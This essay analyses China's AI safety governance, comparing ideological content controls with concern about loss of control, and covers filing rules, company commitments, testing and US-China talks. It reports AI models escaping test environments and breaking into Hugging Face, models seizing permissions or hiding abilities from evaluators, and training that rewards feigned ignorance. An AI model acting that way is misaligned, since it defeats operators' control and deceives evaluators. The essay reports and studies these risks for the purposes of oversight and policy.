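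The preface says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. The section on principles calls for research into shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks, and an appendix of about nine pages in Chinese covers managing the risks of agents.

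This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the ideological concern were pushing aside the concern about loss of control. Loss of control has been in the Framework since 2024, although the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that version 3.0 "explicitly adds" it. Version 3.0 changed the risk's place in the Framework and the evidence for it. Events probably explain much of the change. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026) that models had moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that agents' online actions now affect the physical world.

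#### Signs of merging

The Frameworks also link political content and control of the system more closely than the Third Plenum did. Version 3.0 includes in one short list of model risks both hostile prompts that make a chatbot produce illegal information and models that seize permissions they were not given. It also warns that false or biased training data can damage a model's "value alignment" and lead to illegal output. Under Chinese law, illegal output includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, so an engineer could act on this warning by removing either medical misinformation or political criticism.

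Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, connected the two concerns in a commentary on Framework 2.0 for the Cyberspace Administration's website. According to China Daily, Wang called the aim of keeping the technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang said the purpose was to guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The first two are standard Party concerns, and the third comes from the international debate about extreme AI risk.

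Framework 3.0's principle on loss of control closely follows Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier, including the phrase "always under human control". Qiushi Online's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) reposted Xinhua's notice the day after publication. The notice gives the guiding principle as being more alert to risk and ensuring that AI is "safe and controllable" (安全可控), but doesn't mention models that resist shutdown. An official who read only the notice could reasonably have thought that the framework was about chatbots' answers.

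The ideological concern and the concern about loss of control have so far merged more in wording than in testing. The 31 risks that companies test for before filing do not include resistance to shutdown.

### Compulsory filing and voluntary promises

The biggest difference between the two concerns is that a company must pass the content tests before it can legally launch its chatbot to the public, while no filing rule requires it to test whether its model resists being switched off.

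Until 2026, the main instrument for addressing loss of control was a set of AI safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed in December 2024. The companies agreed to a system of testing that included red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour. Nobody can withdraw a product because its maker broke the commitments. Hu Naying, the safety official at a state research institute, wrote in October 2026 that China should see the industry's commitments carried out so that safety requirements do not remain "on paper", which suggests that companies were not yet keeping all of them.

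The China AI Safety and Development Association has even less power over companies. Chinese research institutions presented it in Paris in February 2025 as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It brings existing institutions together and represents them abroad, but it has no authority to stop a release. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, and that the Cyberspace Administration would keep its influence at home through the yearly Frameworks. Framework 3.0 does name the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international work.

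The Framework has no penalties, but Wen Yuheng told CCTV that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, which gives a company some reason to follow it. Past versions have also led to standards. Sheehan and Singer note that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and that ten days after version 2.0, TC260 was looking for organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

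In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued more specific rules in guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, as The Straits Times describes them, developers should become better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. The planned standard on the basic safety of agents could matter more, since it would be mandatory. Officials have also announced a law covering the full life cycle of AI. If either the standard or the law includes a test for resistance to shutdown, the largest difference between the two concerns will begin to narrow.

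#### What companies and testers did in 2026

Chinese companies have begun to publish more about dangerous capabilities, from a very low base. According to an analysis cited by Thorbecke, developers published a safety report with only 3.6 percent, or about 31, of 857 model releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private, so the figure is a better measure of openness than of testing.

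Thorbecke lists several changes since then:

- **Tencent** published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- **DeepSeek** had outside evaluators examine V4 Pro for the ability to escape its operators' control.
- **Moonshot** made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking.
- **Zhipu** carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
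- **Alibaba** added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

The filing rules required none of this, so political regulation didn't directly cause it, but evidently didn't prevent it either. Competition for foreign customers, the summer's break-ins and expectations of a new law are all plausible reasons, but the list alone can't show which mattered most.

The test results are less comforting than the announcements. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that the basic components of losing human control were already appearing. American models have also broken out of test environments. These cases don't show which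 country's models are easier to control, because the testers used different tasks, tools and levels of protection. A fair comparison would put models of similar ability in the same environment with the same permissions.

### Whose security does "AI safety" mean?

Western analysts disagree about how to interpret China's official interest in AI safety. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued in 2025 that Western experts were wrong to think China agreed with them. Colville named Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among these experts. Clark had written that China cares about the same safety risks as America does.

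Colville's main evidence was the commitments of December 2024. Singer had found a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville replied that 10 of the 17 signatories had also helped to write the national standard for chatbots, which puts core socialist values first. In Colville's view, the companies knew what the state meant by "AI safety" and signed the commitments with that meaning in mind.

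Colville also questioned Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek's R1-0528. All three companies had either signed the commitments or helped to draft the standard. Asked in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, the Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and described the government's efforts to protect the traditional culture of all ethnic groups. Qwen3 suggested some programmes, but also praised the state's own work and favoured government-sponsored initiatives. On another question, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had ever gone through democratisation.

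These answers show political control at work in models whose makers talk about safety. They don't show how the same models behave when someone tries to shut them down. A company that trains a chatbot to recite the official line on Xinjiang may isolate its agents with great care or not at all, and Colville's three conversations would have come out the same way in either case.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* makes the broader charge that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. It cites models that censor text and images, police systems that identify suspects, courts where AI helps to draft indictments, and prisons where cameras read inmates' expressions. These examples are strong evidence that the state uses AI for repression, but weaker evidence of how it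 defines AI safety, because a government can misuse a technology and still fear losing control of it.

Sheehan and Singer accept, more than their critics suggest, that control of politically sensitive content has been "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules, and they write that this is unlikely to change. Colville accepts that scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to talk about catastrophic risks. So the two camps agree on the order of priorities and, broadly, on which rules bind.

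Sheehan and Singer disagree with Colville about how much a document without legal force reveals. Sheehan and Singer regard the Framework as a preview of future standards, aimed mainly at Chinese ministries and developers. They point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. Colville trusts the compulsory tests more than the declarations. Events since 2025 have supported Sheehan and Singer's view, since guidelines on agents and an order for a mandatory standard followed within a year. Colville can still answer that filing is the only safety test that decides whether a chatbot may launch, more than three years after the interim measures.

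The overlap between signatories and drafters is also weaker evidence than Colville suggests. Large companies join standards committees because the results affect their business. Baidu's engineers could have helped write a question on separatism and also designed a test for dangerous capabilities without thinking the two were the same thing. But Colville is right that English readers need to know about the first task before they are reassured by the second.

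Part of the dispute is about values, and no Chinese document can settle it. Colville cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in its own right. ASPI likewise wants "AI safety" to include protection from government abuse. On that definition, a Chinese test that makes a model more obedient to the Party makes it less safe, even if the operator can reliably turn it off. Sheehan and Singer address the narrower question of whether Chinese officials take seriously the chance that nobody will be able to turn a model off.

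The Party's own spokesmen emphasize different AI risks. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risk. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chen put threats to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and cognitive warfare first, followed by cyber threats, and did not mention human extinction. The Straits Times adds that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as dangers to China's critical infrastructure. One day later, TC260 published its warning about AI that improves itself. The difference need not reflect a disagreement, because a security minister is responsible for looking for enemies and a technical committee for looking for faults, and each may have been writing about its own subject.

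### How one concern could weaken the other

The most direct effect of ideological controls is that they take up staff time. Somebody at each company has to keep the political test questions and keyword lists up to date. In a small company, the same few people probably handle everything called safety, so working on keywords leaves them less time for isolating an agent. The loss is likely to be smaller in a large company, because those who can judge whether a sentence insults a revolutionary martyr are seldom those who would build a secure test environment.

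Incentives may do more damage, because managers learn from experience that content failures hurt the company. iFlytek's shares fell sharply because of the article insulting Mao, and failing the content test delays a launch. Customers or officials could also mistake a filing number for a general certificate of safety, although it is no evidence of how an agent will behave with access to a payment system.

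Political training might also teach a model to deceive. When iFlytek's Spark said it had no information about the doctor who exposed the SARS cover-up, it either lacked the information or was concealing it. If developers reward a model for claiming not to know things it does know, they are rewarding a small deception, and Framework 3.0 lists models that hide their abilities from evaluators as a danger. It is an open question whether training a model to feign ignorance about politics makes it more likely to hide its abilities. Researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse openly and another to feign ignorance, then test both for concealment in unrelated tasks.

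In public debate, the official line is hostile to some foreign warnings about AI. Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's talk of extinction as "fearmongering", and Global Times attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. A Chinese researcher who publicly endorsed that call would risk seeming to take America's side.

Yet writers can still discuss loss of control. Qiushi Online published a commentary that agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the danger is real. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, used the metaphor of an AI "Chernobyl accident" in a 2025 academic journal article, *From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance*, to argue for setting safety thresholds, planning for the worst and building in spare capacity to absorb failures. Weng criticizes earlier work for treating AI as an ordinary social risk and neglecting both the people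 responsible and the effects on later generations. The restriction seems to apply less to describing the danger than to proposing one remedy, a slowdown that would leave the United States ahead.

### How political control could help

A state that already inspects models has some of what it would need to test for loss of control. Filing gives officials access to a model before its public launch and lets them block that launch. A government without these powers would need years to acquire them and would meet resistance from companies at each step.

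The Party also has a selfish reason to prevent loss of control. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if that threatens the Party's grip on power. Sheehan and Singer likewise write that AI escaping human control would also escape the Party's. If political security means the security of Party rule, a system that nobody can switch off threatens it even if the system's output is ideologically acceptable.

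The existing system has a serious gap, however. The interim measures exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, but the worst known incidents happened before release or during tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The filing system would not cover a Chinese laboratory running the same test. Hu Naying also writes that China's evaluation methods remain incomplete for the development and testing stage, for high-risk autonomous abilities and for monitoring after release.

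The skills used to check a chatbot for subversion also don't transfer easily to checking an agent. A reviewer only has to read the chatbot's answers, while an agent's testers have to build a realistic environment, give the agent tools, let it work for hours and then search the logs. Hu notes that abnormal behaviour may be hidden among many normal operations and may not show in the final answer. Testers also learn little from a single test about how the system will behave after its developer adds a new tool or widens its permissions.

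Officials admit to shortages even in the narrower task of checking guardrails. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said in CNR's *What Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework Focuses On* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Another official said the intended system would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

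China also has too many large language models for regulators to run a week-long agent test on each one. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000. Regulators don't need to test them all this way, because only the most capable are likely to evade their operators. The grading system in the Frameworks would let officials concentrate on those few. The current filing rules cover a modest customer-service chatbot but not a powerful model that its developer keeps in the laboratory.

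### "Always under human control" in the talks with Washington

Loss of control is one of the few AI risks that China can discuss with the United States. The two governments will not agree on what a chatbot should say about Tiananmen, but both would suffer if a system escaped its operators' control.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By late September, the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the White House that week, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The two leaders still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House told reporters that they had also agreed to call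 the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. China's official account of the AI discussion was a single line, quoted in Thorbecke's December column, in which China called for closer contact between the two governments and for both to "prevent the security risks of AI" and keep the technology "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke calls that the lowest imaginable bar.

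The phrase about human control was in use before the talks. Xi used it in Shanghai in July, and TC260 included it in a document meant largely for Chinese companies and officials ten days before Xi used it in Washington. This is evidence against the suspicion that China talks about human control only to foreigners and about ideology only at home, though the omission of "ideological security" from the English version of Framework 2.0 gives that suspicion some support.

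The wording still leaves room for both concerns, because "security risks", a natural translation of a phrase containing *anquan*, could cover a runaway agent, an American cyberattack or a flood of hostile content. The safety channel will require something more specific. For it to be useful, officials would have to tell a rival government promptly that a Chinese system had done something its makers could not stop. That will be hard for a state that treats damage to the national image as a security risk.
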